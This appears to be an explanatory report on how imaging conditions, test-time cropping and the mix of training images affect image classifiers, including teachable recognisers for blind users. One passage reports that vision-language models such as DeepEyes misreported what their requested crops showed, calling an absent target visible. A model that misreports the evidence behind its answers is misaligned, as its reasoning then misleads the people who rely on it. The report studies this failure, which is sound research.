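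Averaging can do much more harm when the altered images are unlike the training images. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, trained four kinds of model on unaltered images from three medical datasets, then averaged their predictions over 50 versions of each test image with random flips, rotations, crops, colour changes and blur. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. ResNet-18's accuracy on images of bowel tissue dropped from 87.0% to 55.4%.

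For the convolutional networks, the loss was largest with a single altered image, and adding more recovered only part of it. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the altered images, but not errors they all share. The pictures were only 28 pixels wide, so a small rotation or crop changed much of their content, and the loss would probably be smaller at normal resolutions. Shanmugam and colleagues' networks had also trained on flipped and randomly cropped pictures.

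The computation needed for averaging is proportional to the number of crops, so 30 crops take 30 times as much as one. A more elaborate method, MEMO, briefly retrains the network on each test picture to make its average prediction over 16 altered copies more confident. When Taesiri and colleagues used random zoomed-in crops as the copies, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.5% on ImageNet and from 35.9% to 38.9% on ObjectNet. This took 0.64 seconds per ImageNet picture and 1.19 seconds per ObjectNet picture.

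### Vision-language models that choose their own crops

A question about a picture often indicates which part of it matters. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on 4,370 questions about text in photographs, grouped by how much of the image the relevant text covered. They then repeated the test with a hand-drawn crop of the text added to the full picture.

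| Model and input | Text under 0.5% of the image | 0.5% to 5% | 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, full picture | 39.4% | 47.7% | 50.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, with crop | 70.0% | 65.4% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o, full picture | 65.8% | 72.8% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o, with crop | 75.6% | 81.3% | 71.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that small size causes the errors. The much larger gains on small text support this, but the crop also shows the model which text to read, which may be why it helps even with large text. Some of the effect of size also comes from lost detail rather than a mismatch with training. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 pixels, and these photographs averaged 954 × 818, so a crop from the original restores detail that the model would not otherwise receive.

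Zhang and colleagues used a model's own attention to crop images automatically. They divided the attention each part of the image received when the model was asked the question by the attention it received when the model was asked only to describe the picture. This ratio was high around the relevant text even when the model answered incorrectly, so the models often found the text but failed to read it. The software then cropped the window where this ratio stood out most and gave it to the model along with the full picture.

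This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the text questions from 47.8% to 55.2%. On V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in very large photographs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 62.3%. On GQA, where the relevant objects are mostly large, the gain was only half a point. LLaVA-NeXT, which accepts higher resolutions, gained less than 4 points on both the text questions and V*, probably because it already loses less detail.

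Finding the crop for LLaVA-1.5 took about 1.2 seconds on a graphics processor, or 14 seconds without one. The method crops a single region, so it helped little with counting objects or comparing things that are far apart.

Other models learn to request crops while they reason. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters to write the coordinates of a region to enlarge. The software returns the enlarged region, and the model continues reasoning or requests another. Training rewarded correct answers, and added a bonus if the model had also used a crop. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 90.1% on V*, and by 6.3 and 7.3 points on two sets of questions about high-resolution pictures. OpenAI's o3, which also manipulates images as it reasons, scored 95.7% on V*.

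Most of the improvement on V* may come from the training rather than the zooming. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested DeepEyes and two similar models with and without access to crops. The models requested crops for more than 94% of the questions, but the crops added at most 3 points to their accuracy, or about six questions on V*, and sometimes lowered it. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy on V* without crops rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. The training questions included some made for V*, so the model had been trained on similar material.

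The models also often misreported what the crops contained. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the first crop with a random part of the picture without the target, DeepEyes still described the target as visible 98.8% of the time. CodeV, another model, made the opposite error, reporting the target as missing from 87.9% of the crops that contained it. In such cases the crop is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

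Zhao and colleagues suspected that the models had trained on too many questions that did not require zooming. They therefore selected questions for which

accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy with the whole picture alone ≥ δ,

where δ is a minimum gain. They measured both accuracies on the current model, since questions that need a crop early in training may not need one later. They also rewarded the model for answering without a crop when it could do so reliably. The resulting model judged correctly whether a crop contained the target 94.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for DeepEyes. Its accuracy rose from 78.5% to 90.1% on V* and from 67.9% to 77.3% on the larger of the two high-resolution sets. The starting model was again Qwen2.5-VL, which had scored 71.2% on V* in Zheng and colleagues' tests, so scores from the two projects are not directly comparable.

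## Matched or varied training images when their number is fixed

When cropping the test image cannot help, as with unusual viewpoints, a model needs suitable training images. Collecting and labelling images costs money, so the budget often fixes their number. Each added top view of a mug then means one fewer front view, and developers must decide how many of each to include.

### A worked example of the trade-off

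As an invented example, suppose that a classifier trained on n images of a view misclassifies 2/√n of the test images of that view, and 60% of the test images of any view missing from training. If all 1,000 training images are front views, the error is 2/√1000 = 6.3% on front views and 60% on every other view. If the 1,000 images instead include 100 of each of ten views, the error is 2/√100 = 20% on all ten.

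Let q be the share of test images that show other views. Training on front views alone gives the lower average error as long as

(1 − q) × 6.3 + q × 60 < 20,

which holds for q below 0.255. Matching therefore wins until about a quarter of the test images fall outside the chosen view.

Developers can also choose a mix between these extremes. In the table, 82% of the test images are front views and each of the nine other views makes up 2%.

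| How the 1,000 training images are divided | Front views | Each other view | Error, front views | Error, other views | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front views only | 1,000 | 0 | 6.3% | 60% | 16.0% |
| In the same proportions as the test | 820 | 20 | 7.0% | 44.7% | 13.8% |
| Best division | 569 | 48 | 8.4% | 28.9% | 12.1% |
| Evenly | 100 | 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Let p_i be the share of test images with view i, and n_i the number of training images with that view. The best division of the training images minimizes the average error, Σ p_i × 2/√n_i. Moving an image from one view to another stops helping when p_i / n_i^(3/2) is the same for all views, so n_i should be proportional to p_i^(2/3). Rare views then get a larger share of the training images than of the test images, because the first few dozen images of a view reduce the error far more than the last few dozen of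 a common one.

### What images of one condition teach about another

The example assumes that the classifier learns nothing about top views from front views. In practice, some of the learning carries over. Using Torralba and Efros's figure for cars, we can roughly count each image of another view as 0.26 of a matching one. With an even spread, each view then has 100 images of its own and 900 others that count as 234, or 334 in all, and the error falls from 20% to 10.9%.

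Whether this favours matching or variety depends on what a classifier learns from a single view. If each front view also counts as 0.26 of an image for every other view, the error on those views is 2/√260 = 12.4% instead of 60%, and matching gives the lower overall error until 76% of the test images show other views. But a classifier trained only on front views may be unable to learn how a mug's appearance changes as it turns. If its error on other views stays at 60%, while a classifier trained on ten views benefits from the sharing between views, matching loses its advantage once 9% of the test images show other views.

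The digit experiments of Jansson and Lindeberg resemble the second case. Training on varied sizes lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by less than a point at the original size and raised it by more than 60 points at double size. By the same calculation, the varied training set is better once 1% of the test digits are twice the original size. However, digits are easy to recognize, and 50,000 training images are plenty for the task.

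### Experiments with combinations of class and viewpoint

*On the Capability of Neural Networks to Generalize to Unseen Category-Pose Combinations* (2020; journal version 2022) reports the most direct test of variety at a fixed number of images. Madan, Henry and colleagues arranged their images in a square grid, with a row for each class and a column for each viewpoint, and trained networks on only some of the cells. For example, a network might be trained on the Ford Thunderbird from the front and the Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, then tested on the Thunderbird from the side.

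They first set aside one cell in every row and column for the test. They filled the training set from the remaining cells, using the same number of cells from each row and column so that every class and every viewpoint occurred equally often. As they added cells, they took fewer images from each to keep the total number of images constant.

One of the datasets, Biased-Cars, contains about 15,000 realistic street scenes made with rendering software. It has five car models, and its viewpoints are divided into five ranges of 18 degrees, from front to side. Combining the models and ranges gives 25 cells, of which five are set aside and 20 are available for training. With 3,400 training images, a network gets 340 per cell if it trains on 10 cells and 170 if it trains on 20. Another dataset, iLab, consists of photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, with six classes, six viewpoints and 70,000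 training images. Two more datasets contain handwritten digits, one in nine positions and the other in nine sizes.

On all four datasets, networks trained on more cells did better on unseen cells, even though they had fewer images per training cell. However, Zewe (2022), in *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?*, quotes Xavier Boix, the senior author, as saying that as a network gets better at recognising new combinations, it gets worse at recognising those it has already seen. We would expect this from the worked example, since each familiar cell has fewer images.

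The networks had to name both the class and the viewpoint, so the score in these experiments is the geometric mean of the two accuracies. A network that gets 90% of the classes and 40% of the viewpoints right scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%, and so does one that gets 60% of each. A higher score on unseen cells may therefore come partly from better viewpoint estimates. Madan and colleagues report that the two accuracies did not always rise steadily when measured separately, and attribute this to the random choice of cells.

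The number of images probably also made the downside of variety look small. Madan and colleagues chose that number by enlarging each training set until accuracy on unseen cells stopped improving. At that point, the last few images of a familiar cell add little, so little is lost by replacing them with images of a new cell. A developer with 20 pictures per class might find the exchange less attractive.

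Madan and Boix describe a further comparison in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (2022), a video from CBMM, a research centre at MIT. They trained one network on images that closely resembled the test images and another on less similar but more varied images, and were surprised that the second did better. They also found that the number of images mattered only up to a point. In the accounting identity, the second network's advantage would mean that varied training raised a(z) even for conditions it did not include.

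### Neurons that respond to a class from every side

Madan and colleagues looked inside the networks to find out why variety helped. They measured how strongly each unit, or neuron, of the last convolutional layer responded to the images in each cell, and rescaled the responses to run from 0 to 1. A neuron's preferred class is the one with the highest average response. Its selectivity compares this average, â, with the average response to all other classes, ā:

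S = (â − ā) / (â + ā).

Its invariance depends on how much the response to the preferred class varies between viewpoints:

I = 1 − (highest response − lowest response).

Suppose a neuron's responses to the Thunderbird from the five viewpoints are 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9, and its average response to the other cars is 0.22. Then â = 0.88, S = (0.88 − 0.22)/(0.88 + 0.22) = 0.6, and the invariance is I = 1 − (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.8. The researchers combine S and I into a specialisation score, √(S × I), which is 0.69 here. A neuron that responds with 1.0 to the front of a Thunderbird and 0.1 to its side has an invariance of only 0.1, and a classifier that relies on it will probably miss the car from the side.

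The median specialisation score and accuracy on the unseen cells both rose with the number of cells in training. The score was also higher in networks trained to name only the class or only the viewpoint than in networks trained to do both. Pairs of these single-task networks did much better on unseen cells than the shared network, even with an eighth as many neurons. A network that reports the viewpoint has to keep information that a classifier would do better to discard. Ordinary image classifiers avoid this conflict because they name only the class.

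This evidence is correlational, as Madan and colleagues acknowledge, and a network could also recognise new combinations through groups of neurons that are not individually selective. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021) adds some support from networks trained on some objects in every orientation and on others in only a few. The networks recognised the objects with limited training views in some new orientations but not others, and they succeeded where their internal responses stayed similar. Learning carried over between objects only for some kinds of rotation.

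### How much variety a network needs

Sakai and colleagues, who used robot-arm photographs to test new combinations of object and light, used the same design for viewpoints. One of their datasets showed ten types of rendered car in ten orientations and had 3,400 training images. A network trained on two orientations of each car type saw 170 images per combination of type and orientation, while one trained on nine orientations saw about 38.

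When the training set covered the fewest combinations, accuracy across the four datasets was 20 to 70 percentage points lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones, though the paper's chart caption gives the range as 40 to almost 80 points. With about half of the combinations in training, the gap was 10 to 50 points. For the rendered cars, it was still more than 10 points when only one orientation in ten was missing. Accuracy on familiar combinations stayed above 80% in almost all of these tests, so spreading the same number of images over more combinations did it limited harm.

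Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether more training images could make up for missing combinations of two attributes, such as the colour and shape of a rendered object. They trained ResNet-50 to name both attributes. Each attribute had three values, and each value appeared in only one combination during training. When they increased the training set fourfold, from 7,500 to 30,000 images in two of the datasets, accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on familiar ones.

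This result is partly to be expected. If every 3 in the training set is red and every 5 is green, a network can use colour alone to label both the digit and its colour without making a training error. Adding 20,000 more red 3s would not correct this, but a single green 3 would at least contradict the rule. However, networks also did poorly when training included two of the three combinations, so that colour no longer identified the digit. Accuracy on digits was still about 78 points lower for unseen combinations, while the easiest attribute in each dataset lost only 3 to 17 points.

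Accuracy on unseen combinations rose as the training set covered more of the grid. It reached 60–80% at moderate coverage and passed 90% on most of the datasets when training included more than three-quarters of the combinations. Uselis and colleagues chose the version of each network that scored best on the test combinations, so developers without such images would probably get somewhat lower accuracy.

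They explain the improvement by the way the networks represent what they have learned. In the ideal case the internal representation of an image is a sum,

u(class, view) = u(class) + u(view).

Suppose a network represents a mug from the front as (3, 1), a plate from the front as (1, 1) and a plate from above as (1, 4). Changing the view from front to top adds (0, 3) for the plate. If each representation is the sum of an object part and a viewpoint part, the change adds the same for the mug, so a mug from above is at (3, 4) even if the network has never seen one. Uselis and colleagues prove that if representations are exact sums of independent parts, two combinations per value (such as an object or a viewpoint) are enough for perfect accuracy on all the rest. But their networks came close to such sums only after training on most of the combinations.

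They also tested pretrained models, including CLIP, with a small classifier trained on top. These models did better on unseen combinations than a network trained from scratch, and they also improved when the classifier's training images covered more combinations.

### More objects or more views of each

A fixed number of training images can also show many mugs once each or one mug from many sides. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations*, filmed 360 toys and household objects, 30 in each of 12 classes, while someone turned and moved them by hand. They retrained the last layer of Inception-v3 on frames from the videos and tested it on ImageNet photographs of the same classes, where random guessing would give an error rate of 91.7%.

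| Objects per class | Images per object | Training images per class | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 60.6% |
| 2 | 550 | 1,100 | 52.0% |
| 30 | about 37 | 1,100 | 21.4% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 33.0% |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 27.5% |
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 25.6% |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 24.8% |

In the first three rows, the number of images is constant, and spreading them over 30 objects instead of one cuts the error by almost two-thirds. In the other rows, the number of objects is constant, and adding images lowers the error by only about 8 points, mostly from the first five to ten views. A classifier trained on 12 pictures of 12 different objects did better than one trained on 1,100 pictures of two objects.

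However, extra views had little chance to help in this test. Few ImageNet photographs show unusual views. Inception-v3 had also already been trained on ImageNet, which includes most of the 12 classes, and only its last layer could learn from the new pictures. Varied views might have helped much more with test images like those in ObjectPose.

In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) found a case in which many views of a few objects helped. They used head-mounted cameras to record what 14 infants saw at mealtimes. The most common object in a class, such as the child's own cup, accounted for 48% of the views of that class on average, and the three most common for 78%. They then trained three small networks from scratch on images with the same kind of imbalance, and compared them with networks trained on equal numbers of images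 of every object. One pair of training sets had 3,600 rendered images of objects from six classes in random orientations, and the other had 1,500 pictures of animal faces.

The networks trained on the uneven sets were slightly better at recognising new objects, by an estimated 3.8 points, and they did better for every network design and both kinds of image. This doesn't contradict the Toybox result, because the uneven sets still contained rarer objects besides the dominant ones, whereas the weakest Toybox classifier was trained on only one object per class. The networks of Ramirez and colleagues also started with no knowledge of how objects look from different sides, and the rendered test images showed objects in random orientations, so learning one object thoroughly could help. The researchers do not yet know whether the imbalance itself improved recognition or something else that came with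 it did.

The same question applies to video collections, because neighbouring frames are almost copies of each other. *WildBox* (2026), a dataset for locating African savanna animals in three dimensions from aerial video, has 43,280 gazelle labels from three training videos and 28,381 rhino labels from 15. A detector trained on it scored 2.5 out of 100 on gazelles and 5.4 on rhinos. *WildBox* suggests that the number of separate recordings, with their different light, terrain and angles, matters more than the number of labels, though it does not claim to have shown cause and effect. The species must matter too, since plains zebras scored 33.4 with 12 videos, fewer than the rhinos had.

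### Matched and mixed levels of haze and blur

Developers often know what kind of image degradation to expect but not how severe it will be. In *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification*, Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018) compared training at the same level of degradation as the test images with training at a mixture of levels. They digitally added haze, underwater scattering, motion blur or fish-eye distortion to photographs from 257 classes. Haze reduces contrast, as poor light does, though none of these degradations is among the four imaging conditions this report covers.

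For haze, the software mixes each pixel J with the colour A of the air:

I = t × J + (1 − t) × A, where t = e^(−βd).

Here d is the distance to that part of the scene, scaled to a standard range, and β sets the density of the haze. At d = 0.5 and β = 4, t is e^(−2) = 0.14, so 14% of the original contrast remains. The table gives the accuracy of VGGNet-16, a 16-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, for five of the seven levels.

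| Haze in the test images (β) | Trained on clear images | Trained at the test level | Trained on all seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| 1.5 | 74.6% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| 3.0 | 54.0% | 75.3% | 76.4% |
| 4.0 | 41.8% | 72.3% | 73.7% |
| 5.0 | 33.0% | 67.8% | 69.2% |

Mixed training matched or beat training at the exact test level for every haze level except clear images. With motion blur, it did worse on clear images (76.2% against 81.0%) and at the mildest level (71.4% against 72.6%) but better at the strongest (61.3% against 59.0%). The comparison favours mixing because the mixed set appears to contain all seven versions of every photograph, including those in the matched set, which makes it seven times as large. If the total number of images were fixed, mixed training would probably do worse than it did here.

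The networks trained at a single level allow a fairer comparison because they all had the same number of images. Averaged over the seven test levels, a network trained on clear images scored 59.2%. One trained at β = 3.0 scored 74.2%, almost as high as the 75.6% average of seven separate networks, each matched to its test level. When tested on clear images, the network trained on the densest haze scored 8 points lower than the matched network. When tested on the densest haze, the network trained on clear images scored 35 points lower than the matched one. If developers can train under only one condition and do not know what to expect, a fairly difficult one is the safer choice.

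Real haze gave a different result. Pei and colleagues collected hazy and clear photographs of 20 classes and trained on 2,000 hazy images, 2,000 clear images, or all 4,000 together.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on clear photographs | Accuracy on hazy photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 clear | 98.0% | 62.3% |
| 2,000 hazy | 88.7% | 81.2% |
| All 4,000 | 97.7% | 76.7% |

Adding 2,000 clear photographs to the training set lowered one network's accuracy on hazy photographs by 4.5 points, even though it still trained on all the hazy ones. AlexNet, an older network, lost 7.3 points. The hazy and clear photographs show different scenes, so the networks may have adapted to differences other than haze. For the first network, the combined training set still gives higher overall accuracy unless more than two-thirds of the test photographs are hazy, because it raises accuracy on clear ones by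 9 points.

### Matching rendered images to the test

With rendered training images, developers can set the mix of conditions directly. The method in *Attribute Descent* (2022) adjusts six properties of a 3D scene, including the object's rotation, the camera's height and distance, and the direction and strength of the light, until the rendered images resemble a set of real ones. It needs no labels for the real images. Instead, the software compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from the two sets, using the distance

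‖μ_s − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_s + Σ_r − 2(Σ_s Σ_r)^(1/2)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features for the synthetic and the real images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. It tries different values for one property at a time, such as twelve angles in steps of 30 degrees, and keeps the value that gives the smallest distance.

The researchers tested this on vehicle re-identification, in which a model finds other pictures of the same vehicle. The search began with dark pictures of vehicles that all faced the same way. Matching the orientation raised the score from 12.1% to 21.9%, matching the light then added 10.7 points, and matching the camera position added another 2.4. These gains show the benefit of matching over a badly chosen narrow set. A comparison with varied orientations and lighting would be a harder test.

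Once the software had matched the six properties, the researchers also replaced the black background with random street scenes and added objects such as lamp posts in front of the vehicles, which raised the score from 24.1% to 35.3%. The random backgrounds are both more varied than a black one and closer to real photographs, so the gain may come from either difference. The method suggests that developers could match the conditions they can measure in the test images and vary the rest.

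### Augmentation as artificial variety

Developers who cannot collect or render more pictures can alter the ones they have, which is called augmentation. Examples include the random resized crop, mirror images and changes of colour. The mixed training of Pei and colleagues was a form of augmentation, since all seven versions came from the same photographs. Ramirez and colleagues note that developers first used augmentation to enlarge their training sets, and that it later turned out to help even when the set stays the same size.

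Augmentation cannot supply new viewpoints, and it also adds less invariance than one might expect. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) found that networks trained on ImageNet learned invariance mainly from the photographs themselves, and that augmentation only increased this invariance. Most of the benefit of the random resized crop came from shifting the object, even though convolutional networks already have some built-in tolerance for shifts.

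An augmentation that raises average accuracy can still harm particular classes. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) reports that a ResNet-50's accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% when random crops were added to its training. Such losses are easy to miss in the average. If 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes each gain one point, 20 each lose 20 points and the rest stay the same, average accuracy rises by half a point.

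One cause is that an altered picture may no longer fit its label. A small crop from a photograph of a sports car may contain only a wheel, and ImageNet has a separate class for car wheels. If many such crops are labelled "sports car" during training, the network becomes more likely to classify a picture of a wheel as a sports car. The crops in *DeiT III* that are labelled "zebra" but contain no zebra are a more extreme example of the same problem.

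In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2023), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues rescored the networks with labels that allow several correct answers per picture, and many of the reported losses disappeared. Most of the affected classes were ambiguous, often appeared together in one photograph, or differed only in fine details, and augmentation had made the network favour one of two similar labels. Some of the losses were real errors, though. Adjusting the strength of augmentation for individual classes improved accuracy on the classes it had harmed.

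## Recognisers trained on a user's own photographs

Some recognisers have a single user, who takes both the training and the test photographs. A blind person can often tell by touch that an object is a drinks can, but not which flavour it contains. With a teachable object recogniser, the person takes a few photographs of each object and names it. Software then retrains the last layer of a network such as Inception-v3 to tell these objects apart. When the person later photographs one of them, the phone speaks its name.

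In *People with Visual Impairment Training Personal Object Recognizers* (2017), Kacorri, Kitani and colleagues expected the training and test photographs to match naturally. Someone who tilts the phone or covers part of a packet with one hand during training will probably do the same later, often in the same kitchen. A training photograph that cuts off part of the object can therefore still be useful, as long as the test photographs also cut off part of it and the visible part distinguishes it from the user's other objects. In the accounting identity, each condition's share of the training set would be close to its share of the test set, p_test(z), even though nobody had measured either.

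Two habits make users' training photographs differ from their test photographs. People take the training photographs in one sitting, so the background and light hardly change, whereas the test photographs may come from many days and places. They also pose objects for training in ways they don't afterwards. One participant in Kacorri and colleagues' study photographed the narrow end of a box of cereal bars many times in training, then deliberately avoided that side in the test.

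### Own photographs compared with other people's

In the laboratory, eight blind participants took about 30 training photographs and five test photographs of each of 15 groceries. Networks trained on 20 photographs per object averaged 76% accuracy, with a range of 50.7% to 92%. Guessing would give about 7%. Two sighted people did the same task. One, a member of the research team, kept all the photographs nearly identical and reached 99.6%. The other, who knew nothing about machine learning, varied the side, angle and distance and reached 96.9%. This small difference is poor evidence that uniform training photographs work better, because it comes from only two people and the first person's test photographs were uniform too.

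Kacorri and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using the same photographs from each blind participant to test both the network that participant had trained and the networks sighted people had trained. The participant's own network did better in six of eight cases when the networks were trained on 20 photographs per object, but the sighted people's networks did better when there was only one.

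This is probably because a single photograph by a blind person may miss the object. If, for example, a quarter of someone's photographs miss it, a single training photograph has a one-in-four chance of being useless, while a set of 20 will contain about 15 good ones. The two exceptions in the comparison with 20 photographs had similar problems. One participant held the phone so far away and at such an angle that no training photograph of the Diet Coke showed the can. The other photographed the tops of cans and the sides of coffee capsules for training but not for the test.

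*Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (Hong, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar study in people's homes. Twelve blind participants took 30 photographs of each of three snack packets (Fritos, Cheetos and Lay's) of the same size and texture. After each photograph, an app warned them if the packet was cropped or too small in the frame, the picture was blurred, or a hand was in view. After each set of 30, it estimated how much the packet's size in the frame, visible side and background had varied.

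The networks averaged 65% accuracy on a participant's own test photographs, where guessing would give 33%. They averaged 51% on the test photographs of all 12 participants together, and 52% on a set of photographs of the same products, which Lee, Hong and colleagues (2019) had collected from nine blind people for *Revisiting Blind Photography in the Context of Teachable Object Recognizers*.

The 14-point advantage is what natural matching would predict, but the evidence for it is weak. Nine of the 12 participants followed the pattern. If each had an even chance of doing so, nine or more would follow it about 7% of the time. The individual scores also rest on very few photographs. Hong and colleagues give an average of 3.7 test photographs, which is probably per object, since five of the participants took 60 between them. That would make about 11 per person, and for a network that is right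 65% of the time, the standard deviation of a score based on 11 photographs is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 11) ≈ 0.14, or 14 points.

The pooled set also gives more weight to people who took more test photographs. Of the five participants whose numbers are known, the two with accurate networks took 3 and 7, and the other three took 10, 12 and 28. If those three had taken especially difficult photographs, pooled accuracy would be low even without a mismatch. But the pool also includes each participant's own photographs, which slightly narrows the gap.

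Five participants chose to photograph at least one object again after hearing the app's summary. By the app's rough estimates, their new sets had fewer cropped packets (about 16 in 30, down from 20) and showed more sides, but had less varied backgrounds. Retraining raised accuracy on the pooled photographs for four of the five, and on Lee and colleagues' photographs for three. Four or more improvements out of five would happen by chance 19% of the time. Even if the gain is real, it could come from better framing, showing more sides or practice. To separate these, researchers would have to assign people at random to take uniform or varied photographs, then test each person's network on photographs taken weeks later.

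### What people choose to vary

Sighted people can check their photographs, but they may not know which ones will train a recogniser well. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) asked 100 crowdworkers to train a recogniser on three similar objects of their own, such as three spice jars. Each took 30 training photographs and five test photographs per object. The researchers asked for a recogniser that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone".

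The table shows how many people varied each condition. The middle column gives the number who varied it for only one or two of their three objects.

| Condition | Varied in training | Varied unevenly between objects in training | Varied in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 65 | 21 | 57 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 31 | 49 |
| Location | 39 | 10 | 21 |
| Lighting | 19 | 5 | 6 |

Only 11 people varied all four conditions in training, and 23 varied none. Of the 77 who varied something, 47 did so unevenly. In the test, 30 people varied nothing, so they could not tell from their scores whether the recogniser would work in another room. After testing, 22 people said they would change nothing if they trained it again. Their networks had averaged an F1 score of 0.98 on their own test photographs. All 100 people then trained a second time, and the overall average rose only from 0.746 to 0.749.

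Blind users have even less information to help them notice a recogniser's mistakes. In the 2024 study *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, participants missed about half of the mistakes, though they did not find it hard to identify errors.

### Three meanings of consistency

Advice to "be consistent" can mean three different things when someone trains a recogniser:

- Consistency between training and test is what this report calls matching. The user photographs objects in training as they will photograph them later.
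- Consistency between classes means photographing every object under the same range of conditions. If one spice jar appears on both the counter and the table, so do the others.
- Sameness within the training set means taking nearly identical photographs of each object.

Uniform training photographs are a good match for later photographs only if those are just as uniform. Five of the 23 crowdworkers who varied nothing gave this kind of consistency as their aim, and one wrote of "keeping the pictures the same". Kacorri and colleagues' sighted researcher was consistent in all three senses, which worked because the test took place at the same table and with the same habits.

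The crowdworkers' results don't show a clear benefit from matching. Hong and colleagues looked for conditions that predicted the square root of the F1 score, and found that each cropped test photograph changed it by about

0.048 − 0.001 × (number of cropped training photographs).

The minus sign means that cropped test photographs helped less when more of the training photographs were cropped. This is the opposite of their suggestion that cropping in training helps if the test photographs are cropped too. The whole model explained only 28% of the variation between people, so the result is not strong evidence against matching.

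Photographs need to vary in similar ways across classes, because otherwise the network can learn a false cue. Suppose a user takes 30 photographs each of regular and decaffeinated coffee. The regular packet is on a light table in 15 of its photographs and on a dark counter in the other 15, while the decaffeinated packet is always on the dark counter. The rule "light means regular, dark means decaffeinated" is then right for 15 + 30 = 45 of the 60 photographs, or 75%, without using anything on the packets. It fails when the user puts the decaffeinated coffee on the light table.

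The background would have predicted only half of the labels if both packets had appeared equally often on each surface, or if both had always been on the dark counter. Varying the background for only one object can therefore be worse than not varying it at all, especially if the packets look so alike that the background is easier to learn than the difference between them. The red 3s and green 5s used by Uselis and colleagues are an extreme case of this problem.

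The recogniser confused curry with cumin, and one crowdworker suspected another kind of false cue, because the black stove behind the curry looked like the cumin's black cap. Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, saw such cues more directly when 14 children trained classifiers on origami shapes and swapped them. One classifier responded to a boy's blue coat as well as to his blue origami. Another gave full confidence only when a classmate in a colourful shirt, who had been in the background during training, was in view again. Classifiers trained with a child's face in the picture often failed for the next child. These are observations rather than measurements, but the swap exposed errors that the children had missed when they tested their own classifiers.

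### From a clear table to a cluttered room

A personal recogniser can also fail for its own user if the surroundings change. Nine blind participants in a study by Lee and colleagues trained recognisers on groceries at a plain grey table, then tested them there and in front of a crowded bookshelf. Two sighted people's recognisers did about equally well in both places, but the blind participants' generally did worse in front of the bookshelf. The sighted people had filled the frame with the object, which kept most of the clutter out. The blind participants aimed the phone using sounds and vibrations, which were less accurate among other objects. The share of their photographs that missed the object rose from under 2% to 8%, so part of the decline came from aiming rather than from the new background.

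*ORBIT* (2021), by Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, allows a similar comparison on a much larger collection, with 3,822 videos of 486 objects from 77 people who are blind or have low vision. "Clean" videos show an object alone, and "clutter" videos show it among others. The researchers trained networks on the videos of 44 users. They then adapted the networks to each of 17 new users with that person's clean videos and tested them on the same person's remaining videos. The table gives the share of video frames in which the network identified the object correctly.

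| Method of adapting to a user | Clean test videos | Clutter test videos |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each frame with the average features of each object (ProtoNets) | 65.2% | 50.3% |
| Generate the classifier's parameters from the user's videos (CNAPs) | 66.2% | 51.5% |
| Adjust the parameters in 15 training steps (MAML) | 70.6% | 51.7% |
| Adjust the parameters in 50 training steps (fine-tuning) | 69.5% | 53.7% |

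Accuracy falls by 15 to 19 points in the cluttered scenes, although the user, the object and usually the phone stay the same. Some of this drop would remain even if the training and test conditions matched better, because the object is out of view in about 5% of the clutter frames, and Borji found that clutter lowers accuracy even when the training photographs are cluttered too. To measure the effect of mismatch alone, researchers would have to adapt a network to some of a user's clutter videos and test it on the others.

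Averages also hide large differences between people. With ProtoNets, accuracy on clutter videos was as low as 25% for some users.

Massiceti and colleagues found that variety helped when the number of images was fixed. In the first stage of training, they used 96 frames per object and took them from a growing number of videos. Accuracy on clutter videos rose, then levelled off at four to six videos per object. When the researchers replaced the other users' videos in this stage with Meta-Dataset, a combination of ten standard image collections, accuracy on clean videos fell by 6 points for ProtoNets and by 28 for MAML. The standard collections contain far more pictures, but few that are badly framed or blurred. They also contain different objects, and the researchers sampled the collections differently, so the drop is not due to imaging conditions alone.

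### Whose view trains the better network

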